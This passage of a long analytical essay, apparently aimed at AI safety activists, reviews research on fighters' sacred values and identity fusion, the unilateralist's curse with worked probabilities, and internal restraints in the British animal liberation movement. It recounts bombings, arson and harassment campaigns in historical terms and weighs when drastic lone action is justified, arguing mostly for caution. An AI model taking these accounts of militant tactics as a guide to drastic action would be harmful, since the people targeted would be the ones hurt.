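Gómez et al. (2017), in *The devoted actor's will to fight*, did ask fighters about their values. In February and March 2016 they interviewed 56 people who had fought Islamic State at Kudilah, a village in northern Iraq, in the first battle of the offensive to retake Mosul. The fighters were Peshmerga (the Kurdish regional government's forces), Kurds in the Iraqi army, and Sunni Arab militiamen. The team had planned to interview 20 from each force, but it could not always reach the front, and some of the fighters it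 had hoped to interview were killed or wounded first.

The fighters named the values they held sacred, such as an independent Kurdistan or a united Iraq. They then said which of five things they would do for those values: die, let their family suffer, carry out a suicide attack, kill civilians, or torture women and children. Gómez et al. call this a scale of costly sacrifices, but only dying is plainly self-sacrifice, and most of the other acts are atrocities.

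| Force | Interviewed | Wounded in battle | Fused with own force | Average number of acts accepted, out of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peshmerga | 19 | 63% | 79% | 2.56 |
| Iraqi army Kurds | 17 | 47% | 100% | 1.82 |
| Sunni Arab militia | 20 | 45% | 56% | 1.70 |

All the Kurds in the army were fused with their own force, yet they accepted fewer acts than the Peshmerga did. Fusion with comrades therefore doesn't explain the difference between these two forces, though the samples are tiny.

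Wounded fighters accepted more acts than unwounded ones, which Gómez et al. take as a sign that what fighters said matched what they did. But wounds depend partly on orders and bad luck, and being wounded may itself harden a person. Atran and Gómez (2018) add in *What motivates devoted actors to extreme sacrifice, identity fusion, or sacred values?* that wounded fighters had voluntarily returned to the front, which is harder to explain by luck.

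In a forced-choice task, circles representing a group and a sacred value moved apart on a screen, and each fighter had to drag a circle representing the self to one or the other. About 86 per cent chose at least one value over a group, and 59 per cent chose at least one over their own family. Those who put a value first also accepted more of the five acts.

In a follow-up survey of 545 Spaniards, more than 77 per cent chose family over their sacred value. This figure is not quite comparable with the fighters', since the fighters could set two values against their family and the Spaniards had only one. The link between choice and sacrifice is also partly circular, because one of the five acts is letting one's family suffer, and somebody who has just put a homeland before their family has nearly said already that they would do that.

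The 14 Spanish surveys, with 6,649 participants in total, used a milder scale. It included losing one's job and going to jail, but also violence and letting one's children suffer physical punishment. One survey reminded some of its 816 participants of the 2004 Madrid bombings. The people most willing to make sacrifices were those who had read the reminder, were fused with Spain and held democracy sacred. This fits the evidence that fusion has its strongest effects under threat.

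### Strength of belief

In 2015 the team had also interviewed captured Islamic State fighters and members of the PKK, a Kurdish Marxist force fighting against them. Both groups were too small for statistical analysis, and the prisoners had reasons to be careful about what they said. But both sides independently told the researchers that the strength of fighters' belief in their cause mattered more than manpower and weapons in deciding who keeps fighting. Gómez et al. called this "spiritual formidability", and used the term for the PKK as well, although it is secular.

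The 56 fighters at the front rated each group's physical strength, and separately its spiritual strength, by using a slider to make a drawn body larger and more muscular. Fighters who saw their own side as further ahead of Islamic State in spiritual strength accepted more of the five acts (a standardised coefficient of 0.40). Perceived physical advantage had no reliable effect, but a modest effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 56. The fighters rated the United States as physically strong and spiritually weak, and Islamic State as the reverse.

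Results were similar among Spanish participants, with coefficients of 0.22 for sacrifice for democracy and 0.25 for sacrifice for the country. The Spaniards who saw Islamic State as spiritually strong were the least willing to make sacrifices to oppose it, so an opponent's conviction can also discourage people. *Spiritual over physical formidability* (Tossell et al., 2022) extended the idea from groups to individuals in 11 studies with 3,285 people in six countries. People who rated their own spiritual strength highly were more willing to fight and sacrifice for others.

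These results count against the idea that fighters simply weigh the odds, but part of the finding may be just that people with strong convictions say they would suffer for them. When the researchers asked Spaniards what spiritual strength meant to them, 59 per cent mentioned the strength of values and beliefs.

### Whitehouse's general theory

In Whitehouse's theory, people die for a group when they are fused with it and it is under threat. Those who have suffered together feel like kin, so an attack on the group feels like an attack on themselves. Their memories of the ordeal include only those who were there, so they don't feel the same kinship with people who join later. This might explain why the Libyan rebels felt so little for supporters who had stayed at home.

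Groups can also create ordeals on purpose. Some Brazilian jiu-jitsu schools whip newly promoted members with belts. In a survey of 564 practitioners, those who had suffered the harshest whippings were more fused with their school and more willing to risk their lives for it.

Whitehouse gives most weight to local fusion, his term for fusion with people one knows personally. He doubts that anyone would rather die for a nation than for a small group of comrades, and he doesn't think doctrine explains such motives. Among Palestinian Muslims, for instance, regular mosque attendance predicted support for suicide attacks, but frequent prayer did not. But he also discusses the letters and other writings of 661 Japanese kamikaze pilots, which dwell on the nation and the emperor much more than on close family.

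Whitehouse says the theory would be wrong if fusion and threat together turned out to be poor predictors of what people actually do. He also accepts that the theory may not apply to suicide bombers, since nobody has measured how fused they are.

### Objections to the theory

Atran and Gómez object that people also make sacrifices for a cause, independently of any group. They cite the Itza' Maya of Guatemala, who go to great trouble to look after their rainforest because of spiritual values, though they have no strong group bonds today. This shows that values can sustain demanding work without fusion, although tending a forest is a much smaller sacrifice than dying for it.

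Whitehouse had already argued that fusion may be what leads people to make sacrifices for a sacred value, and that measures of sacred values overlap too much with measures of sacrifice. Atran and Gómez answer that they mainly measure whether people refuse to trade a value for material gain, which differs from being willing to die. That seems right for the refusal to trade, but the overlap is still a problem when people are asked to choose between a value and their family.

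In *What Motivates Extreme Self-Sacrifice?*, his Pacific Standard essay about Misrata, Whitehouse writes that fighters risk their lives for one another and not for abstract values. Jawha, whom he interviewed for the essay, also gives the cause more weight than Whitehouse does, telling him that the goal is what matters to a revolutionary.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry also thinks the theory neglects belief. A critique on his website gives the example of Heaven's Gate, an American sect whose members killed themselves in 1997 because they expected a spacecraft to rescue them. Their love for one another might explain why they died together, but not why they expected to be rescued. Whitehouse had pointed out in his article that secular organisations carried out most suicide attacks until 2000. That counts against religion as the general explanation, but not against belief, since secular organisations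 have beliefs too.

Boudry's other example, the lone attacker, is harder for Whitehouse to explain, because someone acting alone may have no comrades to be fused with. The newer version of fusion theory could explain such a person as fused with a cause, but it would have to place less emphasis than Whitehouse does on shared ordeals and personal ties. Crimston and Hornsey (2018), in *Extreme self-sacrifice beyond fusion*, make a related point about people who would sacrifice themselves for other ethnic groups, animals or the natural environment. Whitehouse allows that fusion may have causes he hasn't identified, so such cases may be compatible with his theory, but it doesn't explain them.

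For activists, the most important objection is that willingness to die and willingness to kill are separate. Hansen's *The analytic utility of distinguishing fighting from dying* reanalysed a survey of six religious and national samples. The odds of blaming other religions for much of the world's trouble were a third lower among people who said they would die for their God or beliefs. The difference shrank to 18 per cent after Hansen adjusted for belief in God, prayer and other religious measures, and it varied between samples. Blaming other religions is also much milder than violence.

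In his article, Whitehouse noted that Gandhi's hunger strikes lacked murderous intent but still placed them under the same "logic" as the killings by Jewish Zealots and Ismaili Assassins. Hansen worries that governments might use fusion to pick out dangerous people and end up targeting those who would risk their lives to rescue others.

### What carries over to a peaceful movement

The findings about shared hardship are the most likely to apply to peaceful activists. People who have gone to jail or on hunger strike together may become closer to one another than to supporters who stayed at home, and keep going when others drift away. This closeness may also have a downside. The Libyan fighters felt that people who hadn't fought could not understand them, and Whitehouse thinks this led to distrust after the war.

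The findings about violence carry over less well, because these fighters already had weapons, commanders and the approval of people around them, which a campaigner considering violence in peacetime usually lacks. The Misrata battalions were registered with a military council, and the Peshmerga answered to a government. Feigin, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *When the target matters*, propose that support for violence is a link between fusion and willingness to fight. If they are right, a fused member of a movement that rejects violence would lack that link, unless the member came to disagree with the movement about violence.

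The studies provide even less evidence about when people act against their comrades' wishes. The closest evidence is the Iraqi fighters' choice of a value over a group, but putting Kurdistan before one's family usually meant leaving home to fight alongside other Kurds. Gómez et al. don't report asking anyone whether they would attack after their commander had told them to stop.

Misrata's battalions faced a real decision of this kind in July 2014, according to the political science site Good Authority. Three of the largest began an offensive against a rival coalition that held an international airport. The city's other battalions did not support the operation and at first stayed out. After warplanes bombed the Misratan fighters, killing 70, including two sons of the head of the military council, the remaining 200 or so groups joined in. Fighters and commanders said the bombing left them no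 choice. Nobody measured fusion during these events, but it appears that loyalty to comrades did not stop three battalions from acting alone and then made it very hard for the others to stay out.

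## The unilateralist's curse

Only three of Misrata's battalions wanted the 2014 offensive, but they were enough to start it. In many situations like this, any member of a group can take an action whose results everyone has to live with. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue that such actions happen too often even when every member wants what is best for all and nobody is biased towards acting.

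### The argument

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" gives the example of scientists working on an HIV vaccine who accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery could help people prepare defences, or help someone make a weapon. Most of the team think publication is too risky, but one scientist is in favour and talks about the virus at a conference, after which the information spreads quickly. In another example, any of twenty countries could cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one goes ahead, and the average temperature drops by almost a degree.

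The unilateralist's curse can occur even when nobody is selfish or unusually foolish. People's estimates of an act's value differ, some too high and some too low, and the person with the highest estimate is the most likely to act. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to get closer to the truth because errors cancel out, but its highest estimate rises further above it. Economists describe a similar problem in auctions, called the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value and so tends to pay too much.

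Many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, imported a dozen or two for hunting, thinking they could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. In 1979 the American magazine The Progressive worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it, because its staff believed that nuclear secrecy fuelled the Cold War. Only four governments were thought to know the mechanism, and each had kept it secret. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to tell whether publishing was a mistake.

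### A numerical case

Suppose five campaigners in one movement are each considering the same stunt, which has a true value of −1, meaning it would do more harm than good. Each campaigner estimates that value with a random error, and the errors follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each goes ahead if their estimate is above zero.

A campaigner gets this wrong only when the error is greater than +1, which happens 16 per cent of the time. The chance that all five hold back is 0.84^5, or 0.42, so at least one goes ahead 58 per cent of the time. In general, if each of N people errs with probability p, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

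| People able to act | Chance that at least one wrongly acts | Estimate each should require to bring the chance back to 16% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | above 0 |
| 2 | 29% | above +0.39 |
| 5 | 58% | above +0.82 |
| 10 | 82% | above +1.12 |
| 25 | 99% | above +1.46 |

These figures depend on how harmful the act is compared with how widely people's estimates scatter. If the stunt were worth −3 and the scatter stayed the same, the chance that at least one of five campaigners would go ahead would be less than 1 per cent. People in the AI safety movement disagree greatly about what AI will do and how soon, so their estimates of what a drastic act would achieve probably scatter widely too. Even a quite harmful act may therefore look worthwhile to somebody.

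### Discussing, voting and raising the bar

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. When people act for the common good and any of them could act alone, each should become less likely to do so, by enough to cancel the curse. The principle is narrower than a duty to obey the majority, and people can follow it in several ways.

The most obvious remedy is to talk. If the five campaigners shared their estimates and acted on the average, they would wrongly go ahead only about 1 per cent of the time. But people who could each take the same action may not know about one another, and the HIV scientists could not consult widely without spreading the secret they were arguing about. People also often disagree even after a full discussion.

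They can then hand over the decision while keeping their opinions, which the paper calls "comply in action, defy in thought". With a majority vote, the five would go wrong about 3 per cent of the time. Even letting the tallest person decide would bring the error rate back down to 16 per cent, since only one person's mistakes would count. Bostrom and colleagues mention this rule to show that almost any agreed procedure helps, not to recommend it. As a real precedent, they cite American microbiologists, who in 1974 stopped research that combined DNA from different sources until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines. If nobody can organise a vote, people can try to imagine what the result would be.

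Deciding who should vote is harder. Counting only people able to carry out the act leaves out others it would affect. It also leaves out those who thought the act was a bad idea and so never acquired the means to do it, which tilts the vote towards acting. Arguably, someone who will go ahead whatever the result shouldn't get a vote. A movement with no membership list faces these problems in practice, and some climate protesters have gone ahead even after their own movement objected.

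A person who can't consult anyone can still require a higher estimate before acting. In a group of five, each person would act only on an estimate above about +0.82. A person's decision matters only if everyone else holds back, and if they do, that person's estimate is probably the highest and therefore probably too high. Sensible bidders at auctions lower their offers for the same reason.

This bar also stops some good acts. If the act is really worth +0.2, the bar lowers the chance that at least one of the five does it from 99 to 79 per cent. For an act worth +1, the chance stays near 99 per cent, so the good acts it stops are mostly those that would have done little good. Bostrom and colleagues also calculate the bar that gives the best average results when acts are as likely to be good as bad. It is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four, so the need for caution grows quickly with group size,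 even in small groups.

### Do people already adjust?

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay that applies the game theory of juries to the HIV example, objects that the curse affects only people who act on their own impressions without considering what other people's silence means. Suppose five scientists each have an impression that is right three times in four, and publishing is as likely to be good as bad. One scientist has a favourable impression. If the other four would have published on a favourable impression, their silence means that all four have unfavourable ones. The chance that publishing is good is then 1 in 28, so she should stay silent too.

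But if everyone reasons like this, everyone stays silent whatever they think, and she can learn nothing from the others' silence. She should then trust her own impression, and the same reasoning starts again. The scientists can avoid this circle if each one with a favourable impression publishes only some of the time. With 15 scientists, the right rate is about 15 per cent. The chance that a harmful paper comes out is then about 43 per cent, compared with 99 per cent if they all follow their impressions and about 2 per cent if they decide by majority vote.

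The objection is correct, and Bostrom and colleagues make much of the same point. But 43 per cent is still a lot of harmful papers, and few people considering a drastic act will randomise at the correct rate. The essay cites research on federal auctions in which firms adjusted well, but those firms were experienced bidders with money at stake.

Laboratory evidence is less encouraging. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reanalyses a 1994 experiment by the economists Holt and Sherman, in which people made offers to a seller who knew what an item was worth. When a successful offer implied that the item was worth less, offers averaged 3.78. Fully rational buyers would have offered about 3.00, and buyers who ignored this implication about 3.56. When a successful offer implied nothing about the item's value, offers averaged 2.03, almost exactly the rational amount. The buyers could evidently bid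 sensibly except when they had to work out what other people's behaviour implied. Activists rarely get the repeated, quick feedback that might teach them to make such inferences.

### Shared errors, vetoes and different values

In the numerical case, people's mistakes are independent. But campaigners who read the same essays and talk to the same friends will tend to be wrong in the same direction. If the five campaigners' errors correlated at 0.5, the chance that at least one of them wrongly acts would fall from 58 to 41 per cent, because five similar people are less likely to include an outlier. But the error rate of a majority vote would rise from 3 to 11 per cent.

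A shared bias is worse. If all five overestimate the stunt by 1, each has an even chance of favouring it, and a majority vote approves it half the time. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, point out that this problem is separate from the curse, since the bias would mislead one person acting alone just as badly. Members of a like-minded movement therefore need to hear from people outside it, because voting among themselves is a poor substitute.

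The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block an act. If a project is truly worth +1 and each of five people can veto it, the chance that at least one wrongly does so is again 58 per cent. In a Norse myth that Bostrom and colleagues retell, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so he is not released. Similarly, any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution, although many vetoes simply reflect national interests.

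If a movement requires everyone's consent in order to prevent lone acts, a single member's mistaken objection can block a good action, which is the other version of the curse. A majority vote avoids both versions, at least when wrongly acting and wrongly holding back are about equally bad.

So far everyone has wanted the same thing and disagreed only about how to get it. When people want different things, the most extreme preference can prevail even if nobody makes a mistake. Weitzman (2015) studies this in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, using the example of cooling the planet, which is cheap enough for one country to do alone. Suppose five equally large countries want 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 units of cooling. If each can add as much as it likes and none can remove any, the world gets 10 units, which is more than four of the five countries want.

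Sharing information would not help, because no country is wrong about the facts. Weitzman proposes a vote in which an increase needs a large majority. He shows that if too much cooling is three times as bad as too little, the best rule requires three quarters of the votes to raise the level and one quarter to lower it. In this example the countries would settle on 1 unit, which gives the smallest total loss. The proof assumes that all countries weigh the two errors alike, which he admits is a strong assumption. He also calls his plan for a world assembly naive.

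Real disagreements about tactics usually mix both kinds. Two activists may disagree about a blockade because one expects it to win public support and the other doesn't, or because one objects to breaking the law. Discussion can help reconcile their expectations but may do little about the objection, and a majority has no special insight into what the minority should value.

### Objections from history

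Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the objection they take most seriously, which is that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whose contemporaries wanted to stop them. In the 2013 version of the paper, they concede that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have given in to the Catholic Church, and they call this "embarrassing" for the argument.

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" suggests several reasons why past unilateral acts might seem to have turned out well despite the curse. Those that succeeded may be more memorable than those that failed. Humanity may also have been lucky. If all the mavericks of science were in effect making one large bet that new knowledge would be good, winning that bet would explain thousands of good outcomes. Or people in the past may have been so deferential that the curse was a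 useful counterweight.

If luck explains the historical record, people should adopt the principle now. If the curse was offsetting too much deference, removing it could make things worse wherever people are still too deferential. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that scientists no longer defer too much, since they win prizes for being original and first. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) suggests that people may conform by instinct to about the right degree, in which case a conscious rule would make them too cautious. Neither side has measured whether people defer too much. The historical objection defeats a blanket rule of deference, but it doesn't refute the arithmetic behind the curse. How far to defer depends on how strongly a particular group already discourages acting alone.

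Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, is a harder case. Most officials with access to the papers presumably opposed leaking them, so a vote among people able to leak them would have gone against him. Bostrom and colleagues answer that the vote might include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted to know. This defends Ellsberg's leak, but it also lets anyone planning a drastic act justify it by imagining voters who agree. The 2013 version adds that the principle could strengthen groups that society would rather see fall apart, such as a cartel of mafia bosses who believe they are doing good.

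Stuart Armstrong, another Oxford researcher, accepts the theory but doubts that it matters everywhere, because institutions often deal with the curse already (*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, 2016). He argues that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such dangers. Most new businesses fail, but society gains from people who overrate their chances and try anyway. Even with geoengineering, he expects long international negotiations before any city or country goes ahead.

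He thinks the curse is most dangerous in three situations where such protection is missing: rare disasters, weak regulation and new technologies. His examples include leaded petrol, which arrived before governments could regulate pollution well, and experiments that make flu viruses more dangerous, which scientists assessed with reviews designed for ordinary research. He puts future AI in all three categories. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds the curse in the race to build AI, where developers hurry because each trusts only itself to be careful, and this belief can also justify founding a laboratory.

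Armstrong is persuasive about acts that someone can still catch and reverse. For example, other campaigners can disown a foolish leaflet and print a better one. But nobody can reverse sabotage that kills a guard, and courts can punish it only afterwards.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people already face plenty of pressure against acting alone, from the instinct to conform, loyalty to friends, punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of finding a better way to do things. The essay claims that another general reason for caution would slow progress, so people who want to stop an act should have to explain what specific harm it would do. Its examples of lone dissenters include Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands.

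That last demand is a good one, because it is easy to call anyone who breaks with a group a "unilateralist". The list of heroes is weaker evidence, since it contains only people who turned out to be right. Tubman and Schindler also disagreed with their opponents about who deserved freedom or life, and the model does not imply that they should have deferred to slaveholders or Nazis. A commenter on the essay makes a similar point about Galileo and Ellsberg. This argument does less to justify AI safety activists who act against their colleagues' wishes, because those colleagues mostly share their aim of preventing catastrophe.

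The essay also claims that in dangerous fields, such as weapons technology, people understand the harms well and altruists acting alone are a minor factor. Armstrong's flu researchers are a counterexample, because they defended their experiments as a contribution to knowledge. Other commenters argue that modern technology gives one person more power to do irreversible harm, though one replies that people in every age could have said this.

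Some lone acts avoid most of the problem because other people can still choose whether to go along. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives the example of a state that learns to make advanced AI behave as intended and shares its methods, which other states would probably adopt. If the methods aren't dangerous in themselves, a mistake would do limited harm because the other states could test them first. The case for lone dissent is strongest when others keep this choice, as when someone publishes an unpopular argument, and weakest when the act imposes an irreversible result on everyone.

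### What fusion might add

Nobody appears to have tested whether fused people are more prone to the unilateralist's curse, so any link is inferred from separate findings. One reason to expect a link is that fused people have a strong sense of personal agency, which may lead them to lower their threshold for acting when, under the model, they should raise it.

Fused people may also be more confident in their estimates. Research on fusion has not shown this directly, though their impulsive choices in the trolley experiments are consistent with it. People who feel certain are unlikely to ask whether everyone else's restraint is a sign that their own estimate is wrong. Fused people may also give outsiders' judgement less weight if, like the Libyan fighters, they feel that outsiders cannot understand them.

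One such person would be enough to undo much of the others' caution. Suppose four of the five campaigners require an estimate above +0.82, while the fifth acts on anything above zero. The chance that somebody wrongly goes ahead is then 27 per cent, compared with 16 per cent if all five use the higher threshold. If the fifth also overestimates the stunt's value by 1, the chance rises to 56 per cent, almost as high as if nobody had raised their threshold.

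Loyalty to comrades could instead discourage unilateral action. Someone fused with the members of a movement might see ignoring their objections as a betrayal, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* counts such loyalties among the things that restrain people. Someone fused only with the cause would lack this restraint.

Loyalty might offer less protection when it is confined to a small circle within the movement. Five close friends who have spent a year discussing the same fears may all agree on a drastic act and feel that they have consulted widely. If they share the same errors, their agreement is little more reliable than one person's opinion, and they are still acting without the agreement of the rest of the movement.

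## The British animal liberation movement

The Animal Liberation Front (ALF) consisted almost entirely of small circles of friends who acted without asking anyone else. Members believed that laboratories, farms and hunts tortured and killed sentient animals every day, and that the law protected the people responsible. From the mid-1970s they broke into laboratories, freed animals and burned lorries. Over four decades British animal liberation activists injured a small number of people and killed nobody, though in some cases only luck prevented a death.

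The founders, Ronnie Lee and Cliff Goodman, began as hunt saboteurs, who disrupt fox hunts. They thought peaceful sabotage was changing things too slowly and made saboteurs easy targets for physical attacks by hunt supporters. In 1972 they and four others formed the Band of Mercy, which disabled hunt vehicles and a year later set fire to a half-built laboratory in Milton Keynes. Both men went to prison for a raid on an animal breeder. Goodman then gave up activism, while Lee and about 30 others founded the ALF in 1976. The ALF did about £250,000 of damage in its first year.

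*The Internal Brakes on Violent Escalation* (Busher, Holbrook and Macklin, 2019) studies this movement alongside British and international jihadists and the British extreme right of the 1990s to explain why militant groups nearly always commit less violence than they could. Police and public opinion partly explain this, but members also restrain one another, in ways the report calls internal brakes.

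### A rule without a membership list

The ALF had no membership list. According to its Credo, any group of vegetarians or vegans who followed its guidelines could regard themselves as part of it. One guideline was to take all precautions against harming any animal, "human or otherwise", so in principle a cell that hurt somebody through carelessness was no longer part of the ALF.

This rule was an unusual answer to the unilateralist's curse. Each cell could decide for itself whether to act, but everyone knew in advance which kind of harm they must not risk. The rule was meant to prevent irreversible mistakes and did nothing to prevent foolish break-ins.

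Since nobody could expel a cell, other activists enforced the rule by withholding support such as money, office space and approval. The ALF Supporters Group, founded in 1982, normally gave financial help to activists facing trial. In 1995 arsonists petrol-bombed the White Hart, a pub in Henfield, because two exporters of live animals drank there. The landlord's family were in their flat upstairs at the time. After a long argument, the Supporters Group narrowly voted to refuse the defendants money, though it still offered them moral support.

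Busher and colleagues report that no similar attack followed, and think the vote may have discouraged others. That is plausible, but it is a single case, and their timeline includes a 2005 arson attack at a drug company executive's home, for which ALF activists claimed responsibility. Activists had objected to the pub fire mainly because it endangered innocent people, and many of them did not consider an executive innocent.

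The rule was also easy to evade by acting under another name. Lee wrote in 1981 that the ALF should keep its policy for tactical reasons, but that nothing stopped people from founding new groups that allowed violence against animal abusers. Some people did, and the ALF could then present itself as moderate. Busher and colleagues argue that the rule did more than shift violence to other groups, because physical attacks on people stayed rare for the next 30 years, though nobody knows how many there would have been without the rule.

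### Five kinds of reasoning

The typology has five groups of internal brakes, based on the reasoning they rely on, and 20 narrower types within them. The first group, strategic brakes, concerns what works. In the early 1980s, regional Animal Liberation Leagues began entering laboratories in daylight, sometimes with hundreds of people, to collect evidence while doing as little damage as possible. A 1984 raid on a Royal College of Surgeons site in Kent led to a successful prosecution over badly ventilated cages. Other activists copied the method because it got results and good publicity. Mass arrests soon made it hard to sustain, and the movement drifted back to secret raids at night.

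Moral brakes concern whether an action is right, regardless of whether it works. In 1984 the pacifist publication *Peace News* stopped letting the ALF Supporters Group use its post office box because the ALF was publicly supporting intimidation and physical violence. Its collective argued that humans are animals too, even those who experiment on live animals. Robin Webb, an ALF press officer, took the principle further in 1990. He objected to arson because mice and spiders don't understand fire alarms, and nobody can check a whole department store for them.

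The same concern for animals could justify killing. Jerry Vlasak, a press officer for the ALF in the United States, suggested that assassinating perhaps 5, 10 or 15 vivisectors could save millions of animals. No killings followed, and Busher and colleagues wonder whether he meant it as a threat. But his argument shows that a movement can't rely on compassion alone to prevent killing when its members believe that enough lives are at stake.

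Ego maintenance, in the typology, concerns members' idea of what sort of people they are. Keith Mann, a long-standing ALF activist, recalls in his memoir that he and others stood on the roof of Wickham Laboratories, watching the staff, and could easily have hurt them if they had been the type their critics described. Mann had reason to flatter himself, but stories like this also teach newcomers how the group expects them to behave. *The internal brakes on violent escalation* (Busher, Holbrook and Macklin, 2018), a shorter account of the typology, reports many more such examples among animal liberationists than among jihadists or the extreme right.

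A fourth group of brakes depends on how members define their opponents. Mann described his relationship with the Holcombe Hunt in north-west England as odd. After years of fighting, he could turn up alone to disrupt it without being attacked. One or two of the hunters would buy him a drink afterwards, and one phoned him with the dates of future hunts. Each side had learned to tell the other's reasonable members from its thugs. But fear also helped keep the peace, since the saboteurs knew where the hunters lived and visited their homes when a saboteur got hurt.

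Finally, organisational brakes come from a group's institutions, skills and habits. In 1989, some of the more radical activists launched a magazine, *Arkangel*, to bring the movement together, and more moderate activists used it to criticise the radicals. After bombs went off at Bristol University in 1989 and under two people's cars in 1990, the magazine printed strong condemnations. Even Lee, who had often defended militancy, wrote an article called "Unjustifiable explosions". Secret cells could ignore such criticism, but the magazine's readers knew that other activists opposed the bombings.

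### Letter bombs and car bombs

Activists using one of the new names, the Animal Rights Militia, sent letter bombs to the leaders of the main British parties in 1982. In the winter of 1985–86 the Militia claimed responsibility for six small bomb attacks on scientists' homes and vehicles, and for four car bombs. In April 1986 it announced that it would give no more warnings. The ALF Supporters Group printed the announcement in its bulletin, and several readers wrote in to condemn the Militia.

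Nobody ever claimed responsibility for the two car bombs of 1990, which targeted a vet at a government defence laboratory and a Bristol University scientist. Shrapnel from the second reportedly hit a baby in a passing pushchair. The ALF's fires could also do more damage than planned. Activists hid small incendiary devices in department stores that sold fur, and timed them to go off at night and trigger the sprinklers. In 1987 the sprinklers at Debenhams in Luton were off for repairs, and the store burned down.

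The Justice Department, another clandestine group, claimed 31 attacks in 1993 and about 100 in 1994. It mailed mousetraps fitted with razor blades, as well as explosives in poster tubes. Unlike most of the movement, it openly said it wanted to injure people. A letter bomb sent to the ferry company Stena Sealink, which carried live animals, exploded in a secretary's hands and caused minor injuries. Police charged one man over the Stena bombs.

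Barry Horne, who acted largely alone, was responsible for the fires on the Isle of Wight that the Animal Rights Militia claimed in 1994. The fires did an estimated £3 million of damage. Police caught him with more incendiary devices in 1996, and he went to prison. He went on hunger strike three times in 1997 and 1998, and the Militia threatened to kill five vivisectors if he died. Activists admired his self-sacrifice, but nobody carried out the threat when he died during another hunger strike in November 2001.

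The most violent activists were often the most isolated. According to Mann, a small group who mostly knew one another planted the 40 or so devices in shops between 1984 and 1987. Radical activists told the journalist David Henshaw that they no longer took part in local animal rights groups. Busher and colleagues suggest that people who keep friends outside the radical fringe are less likely to radicalise. But people who plan serious crimes also have good reason to avoid meetings, so their isolation may partly result from their violence.

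### The Huntingdon campaign

In the 1990s activists began campaigning against one company at a time, and closed several animal breeders this way. Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC), founded in 1999, set out to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, then the world's largest animal-testing contractor. SHAC's organisers researched the company, picked targets and published information about them. Lawful protesters and secret cells then each decided how to use that information.

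Ellefsen and Busher (2020) describe how close the campaign came to succeeding in *The Dynamics of Restraint in the Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty Campaign*. More than 250 companies cut ties with Huntingdon during the campaign, and in 2001 government measures that let the Bank of England step in reportedly saved the company from bankruptcy with hours to spare.

Activists put pressure on many people who had little to do with animal testing. They targeted Huntingdon's shareholders, customers and suppliers, and later the suppliers' own customers. They protested outside people's homes, set fire to cars in driveways, threatened to harm children and told neighbours that someone living nearby was a paedophile. In February 2001 three masked men beat Brian Cass, Huntingdon's managing director, outside his home, one of them with a pickaxe handle. Another attacker temporarily blinded the company's marketing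 director, Andrew Gay, by spraying a chemical in his eyes. SHAC's spokeswoman condemned the attacks, but some prominent activists did not.

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2001 | The drug industry's trade body counted seven attacks causing slight injury and 135 visits to people's homes |
| 2001 | A court jailed David Blenkinsop for three years for the attack on Cass |
| 2004 | In the first three months, 32 company directors received threatening visits at home, compared with 10 in all of 2003 |
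| 2005–07 | Activists used incendiary devices in nine incidents in Britain |
| 2006 | A court jailed Donald Currie for 12 years over firebombings of Huntingdon's customers |
| 2007 | 700 police officers raided 32 addresses in Britain, the Netherlands and Belgium |
| 2009 | Seven leading SHAC members received sentences of between 4 and 11 years |

Corporate Watch reports that three of the seven pleaded guilty to conspiracy to blackmail. A jury at Winchester convicted the other four of the same charge in December 2008. Animal Aid's *Justice or repression?* (2009) criticises prosecutors for emphasising hoax bombs and paedophile letters without proving that these defendants were behind them. This is a fair complaint about individual responsibility, although the letters were cruel whoever sent them.

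During the same years, activists in a separate campaign dug up the body of Gladys Hammond, whose son-in-law helped run a farm that bred guinea pigs for experiments. They refused to return it until the farm stopped, which it eventually did. Many other activists were disgusted, and nobody repeated the tactic even though it had worked.

Most of this harassment did not break the ALF's rule, read narrowly. Mann and many others counted only physical injury as violence, so they did not think that burning a car or terrifying a family broke the rule. This limit probably did protect people from injury, but it did not protect families from being harassed and frightened at home.

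### Before, during and after an attack

The typology classifies the reasons people give for restraint, but does not show when they act on them. Busher, Holbrook and Macklin (2021), in *How the “Internal Brakes” on Violent Escalation Work and Fail*, therefore sort brakes by how close people are to a violent act. The first stage, furthest from violence, is building a movement through speeches and magazines, where members argue about principles. A closer stage is planning a particular action. Activists planning a raid on Boots, the chemist chain, chose its kennels over its laboratory because they were less likely to meet security guards at the kennels. Instructions for burning lorries included checking for sleeping drivers first.

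People can also stop at the last moment. The paper gives the example of Kerry Noble, a leader of an American far-right group, who was about to bomb a gay church in Kansas City in 1984. He hesitated, looked at the people around him, saw they were much like himself, and gave up the plan.

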